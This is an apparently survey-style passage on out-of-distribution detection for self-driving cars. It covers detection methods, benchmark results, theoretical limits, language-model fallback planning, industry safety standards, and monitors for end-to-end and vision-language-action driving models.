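Density models trained on one image collection sometimes give higher densities to images from another collection than to images from their own. They also give low densities to rare familiar objects. One remedy is to divide an input's density by its density under an estimated distribution of out-of-distribution inputs, which gives the likelihood ratio used in the optimal rejection rule. However, a good estimate of that distribution is hard to find.

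Reconstruction methods score inputs without calculating densities. An autoencoder compresses an input x into a few numbers and tries to restore it as x̂. The score is the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². Because the autoencoder was trained only on familiar inputs, it should restore an unfamiliar one, such as a deer, badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, notes that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes restore unfamiliar inputs well.

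Image resynthesis starts from the model's labels instead. If the model labels a mattress "road", an image generator fills that area with asphalt. A second network then compares the generated image with the camera image, and the mattress shows up as a difference. The method is slow because it has to predict labels, generate an image and compare it with the original for every frame.

### Distance in feature space

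Features of the same class tend to lie close together, so a detector can measure how far a new input is from each class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z holds the input's features, μ is the class average and S describes how the features vary within the class. Suppose that cars typically vary by 3 units in one feature and by 0.5 in another, and that the two features are unrelated. An input 3 units from the average in the first feature is at a distance of 1, which is normal for a car. The same difference in the second feature gives a distance of 6.

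The formula works best if each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by comparing the input with stored training examples, but searching them is slow.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much the input would add to the diversity of a class. Their diversity score V is 1 for two identical images and 2 for two with nothing in common. For each likely class, they compute

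log V(class with the input) − log V(class without it),

and weight the results by the model's class probabilities. The calculation grows in proportion to the number of features, not its square as with the Mahalanobis distance. With 2,048 features, that is a saving of roughly a factor of 2,000. The method often matched or beat the best existing detectors, even with only 1% of the training data. These were tests on labelled photographs, however, not street scenes.

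### Masks without a known class

Softmax has to divide 100% among the known classes. Mask2Former, a segmentation model, makes it possible to avoid this. It proposes a set of masks, each covering part of the image, and gives each mask its own class probabilities. For every pixel and class k, it adds up

q_k = Σ (probability that the mask is class k) × (strength of the mask at this pixel).

If no mask of a known class covers the pixel, all these sums stay close to zero. A method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns them into an OOD score:

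RbA = −[tanh(q₁) + tanh(q₂) + … + tanh(q_K)].

A road pixel with q = 0.97 for "road" and near-zero values for the other classes scores about −0.75. A mattress pixel with q = 0.05 for "road" and 0.02 for "car" scores −0.07. The higher score makes the mattress pixel more suspicious.

In a survey by Shoeb and colleagues, five of the seven best methods on one benchmark rely on Mask2Former. Several of them, including RbA, use a network with about 200 million parameters, which the researchers consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

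### Training on stand-in outliers

Developers can also show the model unfamiliar objects during training, a technique called outlier exposure. They cut animals, furniture and other objects out of general photo collections, paste them into street scenes and train the model to give these areas low scores or uncertain predictions. They hope the model will respond the same way to objects that were not in its training data.

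Other methods generate the outliers. Virtual Outlier Synthesis fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and draws artificial examples from its low-probability outer region. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies synthetic outliers to object detection instead of segmentation.

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution (OOD) once the model has trained on something like it. If the objects pasted into training images include deer, a good result on deer is little evidence that the model will detect mattresses. They found little research on how the choice of pasted objects affects the result.

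The extra training can also make the model worse at segmenting familiar classes. In the survey's experiments, it lowered segmentation quality on these classes by 1.6 points with one method and 2.5 with another, on a scale of 0 to 100. Since familiar objects are far more common, this loss could outweigh the gain in detecting OOD objects. A method called UEM avoids the problem by leaving the segmentation model unchanged and training a separate module to find OOD objects.

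### Features from foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that is trained on very broad data and can serve many purposes. DINOv2, for example, learns visual features from unlabeled images. These features can distinguish a mattress from asphalt even if the car's own model was not trained to. In experiments with UEM, these features worked better than features from models trained with class labels or captions.

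PixOOD also uses DINOv2, but without stand-in outliers. It models how the features of each known class vary and flags image patches that fit none of those classes. Another method, LR, builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whole objects instead of judging pixels one by one. SAM outlines an object only if a prompt points to it.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar can reveal an object without identifying it, because laser pulses bounce off anything solid. Bogdoll and colleagues describe Open-Set Instance Segmentation (OSIS) as the first detector of unknown objects in lidar data. Its network assigns points to known classes by comparing their features with a typical example of each class. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring leftover points into unknown objects. Ideally, the points from the deer in the opening example would form one such object.

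A later method, MLUC, first draws boxes with an ordinary 3D detector. It then adds up the distances between each box's features and the typical examples of all known classes. Training pushes known objects towards the example of their own class, at the edge of the feature space, while unknown objects tend to stay near the centre. A small sum of distances therefore suggests that the object is unknown. MLUC performed considerably better than OSIS.

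A third method reconstructs the point cloud of a single object and had an average AUROC of 76.3%. It was tested on isolated models of objects, so another system would first have to cut each object out of the scene. Many of the test objects also have nothing to do with driving. In 2022 Bogdoll and colleagues wrote that research on finding unknown objects with lidar was only just starting to grow.

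Detecting changed conditions, such as rain, is a separate problem. One lidar detector learned to map clear-weather scans inside a sphere and scored each scan by its distance from the sphere's centre. In simulation, the correlation between this score and the amount of rain was as high as 0.82.

Radar works better in rain but produces ghost targets, which are reflections that look like real vehicles. One method was trained to find them by comparing each radar point with the lidar points around it. Its developers had also labelled the ghosts by comparing radar with lidar, so the test partly measured how well the method reproduced the labelling rule.

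### Two measures for pixels

The segmentation benchmarks treat OOD pixels as positive, so their false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD pixels. This fixes the miss rate at 5%, which is the reverse of the measure in the ODIN paper.

The other common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of OOD pixels in the test.

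Suppose that a million road pixels include 1,000 that belong to a lost box. Catching 950 of them gives these results:

| Familiar pixels flagged | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 800 | 54% |
| 22.57% | about 225,000 | 0.4% |

However, a detector can score well on pixels and still miss whole objects. If a test contains a fallen crate of 50,000 pixels and a brick of 500, a detector that misses the brick completely can still catch 99% of the OOD pixels. The benchmarks therefore also check how well the flagged regions match whole objects, and combine the hits, misses and false detections in an F1 score.

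### Results on two benchmarks

Shoeb and colleagues collected results on two sets of photographs of obstacles on the road. The SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 different obstacles. The version of LostAndFound they used has 1,043 images with obstacles from seven categories. Its images closely resemble those in Cityscapes, the dataset on which the underlying models were trained.

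| Method | Type | Familiar pixels flagged, SMIYC | Familiar pixels flagged, LostAndFound | AUPRC, SMIYC | AUPRC, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Masks, stand-in outliers | 0.08% | 22.57% | 95.1% | 79.3% |
| UEM | DINOv2, stand-in outliers | 0.10% | 1.45% | 94.4% | 81.0% |
| LR | SAM, stand-in outliers | 0.20% | 100% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | 0.30% | 4.46% | 88.9% | 85.1% |
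| Image resynthesis | Reconstruction | 4.70% | 8.82% | 37.7% | 57.1% |
| Maximum softmax | Model output | 16.60% | 33.20% | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| Embedding density | Density | 46.38% | 10.36% | 0.8% | 61.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement | 50.31% | 35.55% | 4.9% | 36.8% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement | 77.20% | 82.03% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

RbA wrongly flagged the smallest share of familiar pixels on SMIYC, but almost 300 times that share on LostAndFound, even though LostAndFound looks more like its training data. Its AUPRC fell much less. RbA probably still gave most obstacle pixels high scores, but catching the last few per cent required a much lower threshold. Testing only on SMIYC would not have revealed the increase in wrongly flagged pixels.

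LR had the best object-level F1 score on LostAndFound, 72.6%, but it also flagged every familiar pixel there when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. The likely reason is that SAM left some obstacles without a mask. If more than 5% of obstacle pixels share the lowest possible score, the detector can catch 95% of them only by flagging the whole road. LR may therefore outline the obstacles it finds very well but miss others altogether.

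The ensemble did little better than random guessing, which would flag 95% of familiar pixels. The methods in the table use different underlying networks, some much older than others, so this result doesn't show that disagreement is useless in general.

Shoeb and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by testing simple scores on one network with DINOv2 features. Entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probability, wrongly flagged 4.27% of familiar pixels on SMIYC and 14.86% on LostAndFound. After training with stand-in outliers, a method called outlier exposure, these rates fell to 0.99% and 1.15%. This is good evidence that the method helps on these benchmarks, though it lowered segmentation quality on familiar classes by about two points.

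### What the benchmarks leave out

Both benchmarks score only the road surface, so missing a deer on the verge or raising a false alarm on a hedge doesn't affect the score. Some methods exploit this by learning what empty road looks like and flagging everything else. In a real car, these methods would first need another network to find the road, and that network could also make mistakes. The datasets that Zhao and colleagues list as covering the surroundings either have only 60 to 275 test images or use pasted-in objects.

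The object-level scores also ignore flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,250 pixels, a 30-centimetre box at 100 metres covers about 46 pixels. A car at 70 mph needs about 160 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², and the box covers even fewer pixels at that distance, so the filter can discard detections made early enough for the car to stop. It also excludes small, scattered false alarms from the scores.

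The SMIYC benchmark flags pixels using the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 score on the labelled test images. A developer doesn't have such labels for the objects a car will meet. Some detectors work well only within a narrow range of thresholds, and this procedure hides how badly they might do with a slightly different one.

The scenes are also simple. Letting animals loose in traffic for a recording would be dangerous, so most of the obstacles are small objects placed on quiet roads. Few of them move or are partly hidden. The driving sequences in the WayPOP benchmark fill part of this gap.

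### Other weather and other cities

A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. Distance-based detectors were the most accurate and consistent overall, closely followed by density-based ones. Reconstruction methods were less reliable. These findings are compatible with the poor result for embedding density on SMIYC, because judging whether a whole image shows fog is a different task from finding a box on the road.

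A distance-based detector that ranks first in a comparison may still not be good enough for a car. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject doubtful pixels from three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They tested whether each network could keep its risk, a measure of wrongly labelled area, at or below 15% while labelling at least half of the pixels.

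| Test images | AUROC of the distance | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 88–89% | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 72–79% | 46–93% |
| BDD100K, United States | 61–73% | under 1% |

All three networks passed in new cities from the same collection. On the American images, the monitor would have had to reject more than 99% of the pixels. All these collections used the same classes, but their cameras, streets and labelling rules differed.

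The segmentation networks were also much less accurate on the American images, so the distance was worst at identifying errors on the images that had the most. For one network, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones. The results are optimistic in one respect, since Henriksson and colleagues adapted the range of thresholds to each image, which a car could not do while driving.

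### When high confidence is a bad sign

Better training on familiar objects cannot solve the whole problem. As the earlier example from Narasimhan and colleagues showed, even a perfect classifier can fail to separate a deer from a known object. It can also rank the two in the wrong order. If u is an object's true chance of belonging to an unknown class, a perfect classifier of the known classes reports

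(true chance of the class) / (1 − u).

As u grows, the denominator shrinks and the reported probability rises. Take two invented objects:

| | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Deer | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal at the roadside | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Half-hidden car | 60% | 20% | 19% | 1% | 61% |

Any softmax threshold strict enough to reject the animal also rejects the car. The best rule for finding the unknown class rejects an object when u, the probability that it belongs to that class, is above a fixed limit. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rejecting objects whose softmax probability is too high compared with the true probability of the class. The maximum logit can fail because it also contains no information about the unknown class.

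This can happen, but it may not be typical. On SMIYC, maximum softmax flagged 16.60% of familiar pixels, far fewer than the 95% expected from guessing.

### Why familiar data cannot give a guarantee

Franc and colleagues prove a more general limit on every detector that learns from familiar data alone. They use a standard definition of learnability called "probably approximately correct". Under this definition, an algorithm given enough training examples must come within any chosen margin of error of the best possible monitor, at any chosen level of confidence. The number of examples needed can depend on the margin and the confidence level, but not on what the familiar and unfamiliar inputs look like. They show that no algorithm can do this if it has at least two different monitors to choose from.

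The best monitor depends on which unfamiliar objects the car will meet. In a hypothetical case, a monitor must accept 99% of familiar objects, but 1% of familiar objects look exactly like deer to its sensors and another 1% look exactly like mattresses. It can therefore reject objects that look like deer or those that look like mattresses, but not both. The best monitor rejects the deer lookalikes in a region where all unfamiliar objects are deer, and the mattress lookalikes where they are all mattresses, because it then misses no unfamiliar objects.

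The familiar data are identical in both regions, so developers cannot use them to decide which monitor to install, no matter how much they collect. The wrong monitor misses every unfamiliar object.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that make assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. Distance methods assume that these inputs lie far from familiar ones, and reconstruction methods assume that they are hard to reconstruct. Either assumption may hold for most unfamiliar objects on a given road, but testing it requires some information about those objects.

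### Learning from recorded drives

Recordings from cars in service can supply that information. They contain mostly familiar inputs and a few OOD ones, and nobody has to label which is which. Franc et al. and Narasimhan et al. both compare such recordings with a collection of familiar inputs.

Let r(x) be how many times more common an input is in the recordings than in the familiar collection, and let π be the share of OOD inputs in the recordings. Since the recordings are a mixture of both kinds,

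r(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x),

where g(x) is the likelihood ratio that the optimal rejection rule needs. Solving for it gives

g(x) = [r(x) − (1 − π)] / π.

Developers can estimate r(x) by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Narasimhan and colleagues then find π from inputs that are certain to be familiar. For these inputs, g(x) is zero, so r(x) equals 1 − π. If r(x) is 0.99 for them, π is 1%, and an input three times as common in the recordings as in the other collection has a likelihood ratio of 201.

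Franc and colleagues tested their version, called POSCOD, on ImageNet photographs, using the same combined error measure as in their experiment with labelled OOD images. On the collection where the softmax score had an error of 17.5%, POSCOD had an error of 6.4%, close to the 6.1% they achieved with labels. Half of the images in the unlabelled mixture were OOD, a far larger share than a car would record, but the researchers report similar results across a wide range of OOD shares.

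In one experiment by Narasimhan and colleagues, only 10% of the mixture was OOD, and the test contained the same kinds of unfamiliar image as the mixture. Their method had the lowest error on five of seven collections. In another experiment, 90% of the mixture was OOD, but the test contained different kinds of unfamiliar image, and versions of the method that used only familiar data often did better.

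A real base rate would make the estimate much harder. If π is 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.01 in r(x) changes the likelihood ratio by 100, far more than the ratio of about 10 at which the monitor in the earlier example should reject an object. Developers could raise the share of OOD inputs by searching the recordings for unusual scenes. But a search for construction zones would also bring in thousands of ordinary traffic cones, and the classifier would learn to associate cones with OOD inputs.

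The classifier also learns any other difference between the collections, such as wet roads or a new camera, whether or not that difference causes errors. A fleet moving to a new region has no recordings from there, so its detector would again depend on an assumption about what unfamiliar objects look like.

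## What a car needs beyond a detector

A detector can flag an object as unfamiliar, but the car still has to decide how to respond. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detecting an unknown object should change a car's plans. Avoiding such an object is hard because the planner has to predict how it will move. An animal on the road calls for a different response than lost cargo. A detector may also flag both a billboard and a pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit as unusual, though only the pedestrian can step into the road.

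### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but many detectors would flag the ceiling as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues want task-aware detectors, which ignore features that don't affect the robot's task. Two methods from 2025 try to do this for cars by using an object's location.

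In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from the pixel scores of RbA, the mask-based method. They multiply these scores by a mask that is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, which removes alarms caused by hedges and distant buildings. They then mix the original scores back in, because a tall object on the road also covers part of the background in the image. Finally, the Segment Anything Model outlines whole objects.

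On one set of 60 photographs, the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged fell from 6.9% with RbA to 4.0%. The most accurate version takes 0.37 seconds per image, twice as long as RbA. Zheng and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a car at 70 mph covers more than 11 metres in that time.

The mask can also leave out the object it is supposed to reveal. If the segmentation model labels a mattress on the road "car", the mask has a hole where the mattress is. Zheng and colleagues intend to fill such holes by shrinking the mask and then expanding it, but that order removes stray specks of road and leaves holes open. The mattress could only be recovered in the second step.

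Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, replace the usual classes with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone in front of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its depth in metres is

2 × speed (in m/s) + a minimum safe distance.

The detector receives a camera image, lidar points, speed and steering angle, and has to learn its rule from labelled examples. Taha and colleagues trained it on about 34,000 samples from a driving simulator and tested it with 11 kinds of object missing from the training data, including a hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag.

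They measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It was 0.79 for harmful objects of familiar kinds, 0.65 for harmful objects of new kinds and 0.34 for harmless objects of new kinds. The last figure is low mainly because they counted every box the detector drew around nothing as an error on new objects. Without those boxes, both figures for new kinds rise to about 0.72. The most common misclassification was calling an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is a fairly mild mistake.

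A detector trained without conventional classes can locate objects that were absent from its training data, at least in a simulator whose training scenes also contained many static objects. This finding is more useful than the danger-zone formula, which a planner could apply to any object whose position it knows.

The formula itself is less suitable for fast roads. The zone grows in proportion to speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed:

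| Speed | Zone depth, without the minimum distance | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 27 m | 11 m | 30 m |
| 50 mph | 45 m | 31 m | 83 m |
| 70 mph | 63 m | 61 m | 163 m |

At 70 mph, by the time an object enters the danger zone, the car can do little but brake at full force. Both methods also judge danger by location, so a deer on the verge is outside both the road mask and the danger zone until it jumps into the road.

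### An unknown object at motorway speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) when its detector flags an unknown object in its lane 120 metres ahead. The car will reach the object in 3.8 seconds.

| Response | Distance needed | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with hard braking (8 m/s²) | 61 m | 1.9 s |
| Change lanes | 83 m | 1.2 s |
| Stop with moderate braking (3 m/s²) | 163 m | Too late |
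| Wait 10 seconds for a remote operator | 313 m | Too late |

The lane-change figure assumes that the car moves 3.5 metres sideways, accelerating sideways at 2 m/s² for the first half of the manoeuvre and decelerating at the same rate for the second. This takes 2 × √(3.5/2), or about 2.6 seconds.

Hard braking works on a dry road, although a driver following closely may hit the car from behind. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 122 metres to stop, so it is already too late.

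Changing lanes requires an empty lane and the earliest decision. It also requires predicting movement, because a deer may run into the lane the car has just chosen.

If the car brakes moderately all the way, it hits the object at 36 mph. That is acceptable for an empty carton but not for a deer or an engine block.

A remote operator can't answer before the car reaches the object. Once the car has stopped, an operator could help it find a way around, if they judge the scene correctly and aren't busy with other cars. The Austin school bus case and the San Francisco blackout showed that neither is certain.

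The car can also check with a second sensor, such as lidar. Lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are 21 centimetres apart at 120 metres, so a box 30 centimetres high reflects only one or two rows of points. The car may be able to tell from those points that the object is solid, but not whether it is cardboard or steel. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar may both fail.

Combining responses works better. If the car starts braking at 3 m/s² as soon as the detector flags the object, it has 3.6 seconds instead of 1.9 before it must brake hard. Meanwhile, its sensors get a closer view. If the car identifies the object as a plastic bag after one second, it has lost only about 7 mph.

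Even this mild response would be tiresome if the detector often raised false alarms. In the earlier example with 100 objects per mile, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar objects would raise about one false alarm per mile. The car would have to brake only for objects in or near its path, which again requires predicting where they will go.

### Asking a language model what to do

Engineers can't write a separate rule for every strange object. Large language models, and vision-language models that also accept images, were trained on far more varied material than any driving dataset contains, so some researchers use them to choose the car's fallback. However, the models may take too long to respond.

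*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the work between a fast model and a slow one. The fast model turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, which AESOP compares with stored embeddings of ordinary scenes. If even the closest match is too different, the slow model, a large language model, decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps several escape routes open for as long as the answer could take.

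The fast check runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. This implies that GPT-4 took about 18 seconds, during which the car on the motorway would travel more than half a kilometre. Newer models may be quicker, but even a two-second answer would come too late unless the car braked gently while waiting. Sinha and colleagues tested the system on drones and in a driving simulator, where they recreated recent failures of self-driving cars.

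In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that does its slow computation before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, it regularly uses a vision-language model to mark possible places of refuge in the camera image, such as an empty flat roof for a drone or a vacant road shoulder for a car, and stores their positions. Another model lists possible failures, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a monitor raises an alarm, the system plans a path to a stored refuge and avoids places whose descriptions resemble an item on the list.

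Ganai and colleagues tested how well the system recognises unsafe descriptions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of safe descriptions judged correctly and the share of unsafe descriptions judged correctly. The first three rows show results for different embedding models used with a list of ten failure modes. The other rows show results from asking a language model directly.

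| Model | Invented driving scenes | Legged robot in a room under construction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 90% | 66% |
| Voyage AI embeddings | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 78% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 87% |

In each column, a different embedding model does best, and it beats the language models. A developer who chose OpenAI's embeddings based on the driving scenes would have got a poor result on the robot. The language models are slower but more consistent.

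Stored refuges also go out of date quickly on a motorway. At 70 mph, if the vision-language model takes five seconds to answer, a stretch of shoulder that was 200 metres ahead when the car sent the image is only 44 metres ahead when the answer arrives. That is too close for the car to stop there. The researchers tested whole fallback manoeuvres with drones, whose speed and surroundings are very different from a car's on a motorway.

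The car also needs a default for when the model returns no usable answer. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model chooses an escape route for a ship after a separate alarm goes off. If the request times out or the answer has the wrong format, the ship holds its position and the system notifies a remote operations centre. A car has no equally safe default, since stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

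*Vision and Language* (2026) tested a quicker way to use such models, which is to compare the camera image with written descriptions of hazards. Descriptions of particular categories caused fewer false alarms than the word "hazard" alone. The method worked best for hazards that change the whole scene, such as poor visibility, so a small object in the lane is probably harder to detect. The study concludes that a real car would need calibrated thresholds and clear limits on when language may influence its driving.

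### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection can support one at each stage of a system's life:

| Stage | What OOD detection is for | Evidence it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Deciding which inputs lie outside the design and what should happen when one arrives | A measurable requirement, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate |
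| Data | Finding gaps, wrong labels and images that don't belong | An argument that the data are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced |
| Training and verification | Finding conditions that the model has not learned to handle | Results from independent testers on separate data |
| Operation | Flagging strange inputs, gradual changes and new situations | Records of whether the original assumptions still hold |

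The first stage matters because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. Engineers also have to decide early where an alarm goes, because a car that can't pass it to the planner in time may need a different architecture.

If cars in service keep encountering a new kind of vehicle, the developers may have to go back and revise the operational design domain (ODD), collect data, retrain both the model and the detector, and update the safety case.

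For the object on the motorway, a developer might claim that the car can stop for any object at least 30 centimetres high at speeds up to 70 mph. Good benchmark results would support only part of that claim. The developer would also have to show that:

- the detector finds such objects at least 120 metres away, including at night;
- the alarm reaches the planner within a fixed time, even when the processor is busy;
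- the planner responds correctly to an object without a class;
- the brakes can stop the car on the surfaces included in the ODD.

Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long detection takes, and even fewer give the worst case. If a detector averages 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs a full second, the car will sometimes travel 31 metres before it reacts.

They caution mainly against equating "out-of-distribution" (OOD) with "unsafe" and then treating a detection score as a measure of safe operation, as some researchers do. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time may miss the object that causes a crash. Most studies examine how OOD inputs affect the machine-learning model but don't trace how the resulting errors affect the rest of the system.

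The review also describes two gaps that more testing may not close. One is between what the developers intended and what they wrote down, since nobody can fully specify an open road. The other is between what an object is and how it looks, because an object of a new class may have much the same texture and shape as a familiar one.

Evidence from a detector's own training can also be misleading. The review cites a test of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data reduced overall performance, and many methods could not separate misclassified familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Detectors built on large general-purpose models, like those trained on stand-in outliers, may already have been trained on the objects that are supposed to be new to them.

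### What the standards require and leave open

Four documents shape much of this work in the car industry. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or others could still prevent harm, and higher numbers mean harm is harder to prevent.

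If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the required level of rigour. A total of 10 leads to level D, the strictest, 9 to C, 8 to B and 7 to A. Engineers might choose S3 and C3 for a camera fault that could hide an object on the motorway from a car with nobody on board to take over. The total is then 10 (level D) if they expect such objects on almost every drive (E4), but 7 (level A) if they consider them very rare (E1). The level therefore depends on a frequency that developers may only be able to guess for unfamiliar objects.

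A model that labels a deer as a car may be working as designed. ISO 21448 was written for this kind of hazard and covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTIF as concerned with insufficiencies in what a system is meant to do or in how developers implemented it. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

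ISO 21448 leaves developers to justify what counts as acceptable, and it provides no way to determine how many unknown scenarios remain. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing would reveal only about 1% of them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers data, training, verification, monitoring in operation and the argument that connects the evidence, but it doesn't require a particular detector or set a universal miss rate. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and continued monitoring of whether its claims hold. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so two companies could follow it and choose very different thresholds for rejecting an unknown object.

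These standards are not binding by themselves, though laws and contracts can refer to them. An amended NHTSA order that took effect in June 2025 bound companies in the United States, but it required them to report crashes, not harmless perception errors. California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways in autumn 2026 reduced exposure to a known weakness but did not specify how the company should detect unfamiliar objects.

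### Driving without a list of classes

*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) traces a shift from separate perception and planning modules to end-to-end systems, and then to vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model takes in images and produces a planned path, often with a written explanation of its reasoning.

The term "novel-class input" assumes a fixed list of classes, which an end-to-end model may not have. The model outputs a path, and its possible outputs always include a path around the deer. The deer can still be unfamiliar because the training data contained nothing like it, but this no longer guarantees an error. The out-of-model-scope criterion is easier to apply to these models, since one can still ask whether the output is right. But many paths may be safe, so someone has to define which ones count as errors.

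*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports encouraging results on predicting when VAD, an end-to-end planner, fails on the nuScenes driving scenes. In the main test, a plan counted as a failure if it was more than two metres off on average. A monitor trained on the planner's internal values predicted these failures with an AUROC of 86.8%. A monitor that used only 24 numbers describing the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 92.4%. Adding the internal values to those numbers brought no clear improvement.

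The planned path helps define the error in this test, which could give the simpler monitor an unfair advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures such as coming too close to another road user or touching the road boundary, whose labels depend on information that the 24 numbers don't contain. The internal values again brought no clear benefit, so a company that buys a sealed driving system might be able to monitor it from outside.

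But the 24 numbers don't describe the scene. If the planner chooses the same path at the same speed with and without a deer on the road, this monitor gives both plans the same score. It has probably learned which manoeuvres tend to go wrong, which helps with common errors but not much with a new object that the planner ignores.

A VLA model's written reasoning offers another way to check it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA model made by NVIDIA. They first judged by hand whether each explanation was grounded in the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. One hundred passed. For those, they compared the explanation with the path:

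| | Paths | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the explanation | 74 | 2 (3%) |
| Path does not match | 26 | 7 (27%) |

A mismatch between the explanation and the path is therefore a useful warning sign. Detecting one automatically is difficult because the explanation may be "keep lane" while the path is a list of coordinates that curves with the road. When Yu and colleagues gave language models information about the path's position relative to the lane, the models' F1 scores for finding mismatches rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, but false alarms remained common.

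The 50 explanations that failed the first check are a more serious obstacle. In 43 of them, the model relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in lane. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. But in a car, nobody would be there to remove the bad explanations. If the model misses the object on the motorway, writes that the road is clear and plans to drive straight on, the explanation matches the path, so the monitor accepts both.

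*Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) questions the usual reason for keeping a language model in a driving system, which is to deal with rare situations. It argues that these situations have the least data for teaching the model to connect language with action. Some systems save time by using the language model only for scenes that seem to need it. This requires an implicit judgement about which scenes are unfamiliar, and the paper finds that developers have not checked that judgement against any measure of distribution shift. The evaluations it reviewed did not use existing methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs while driving.
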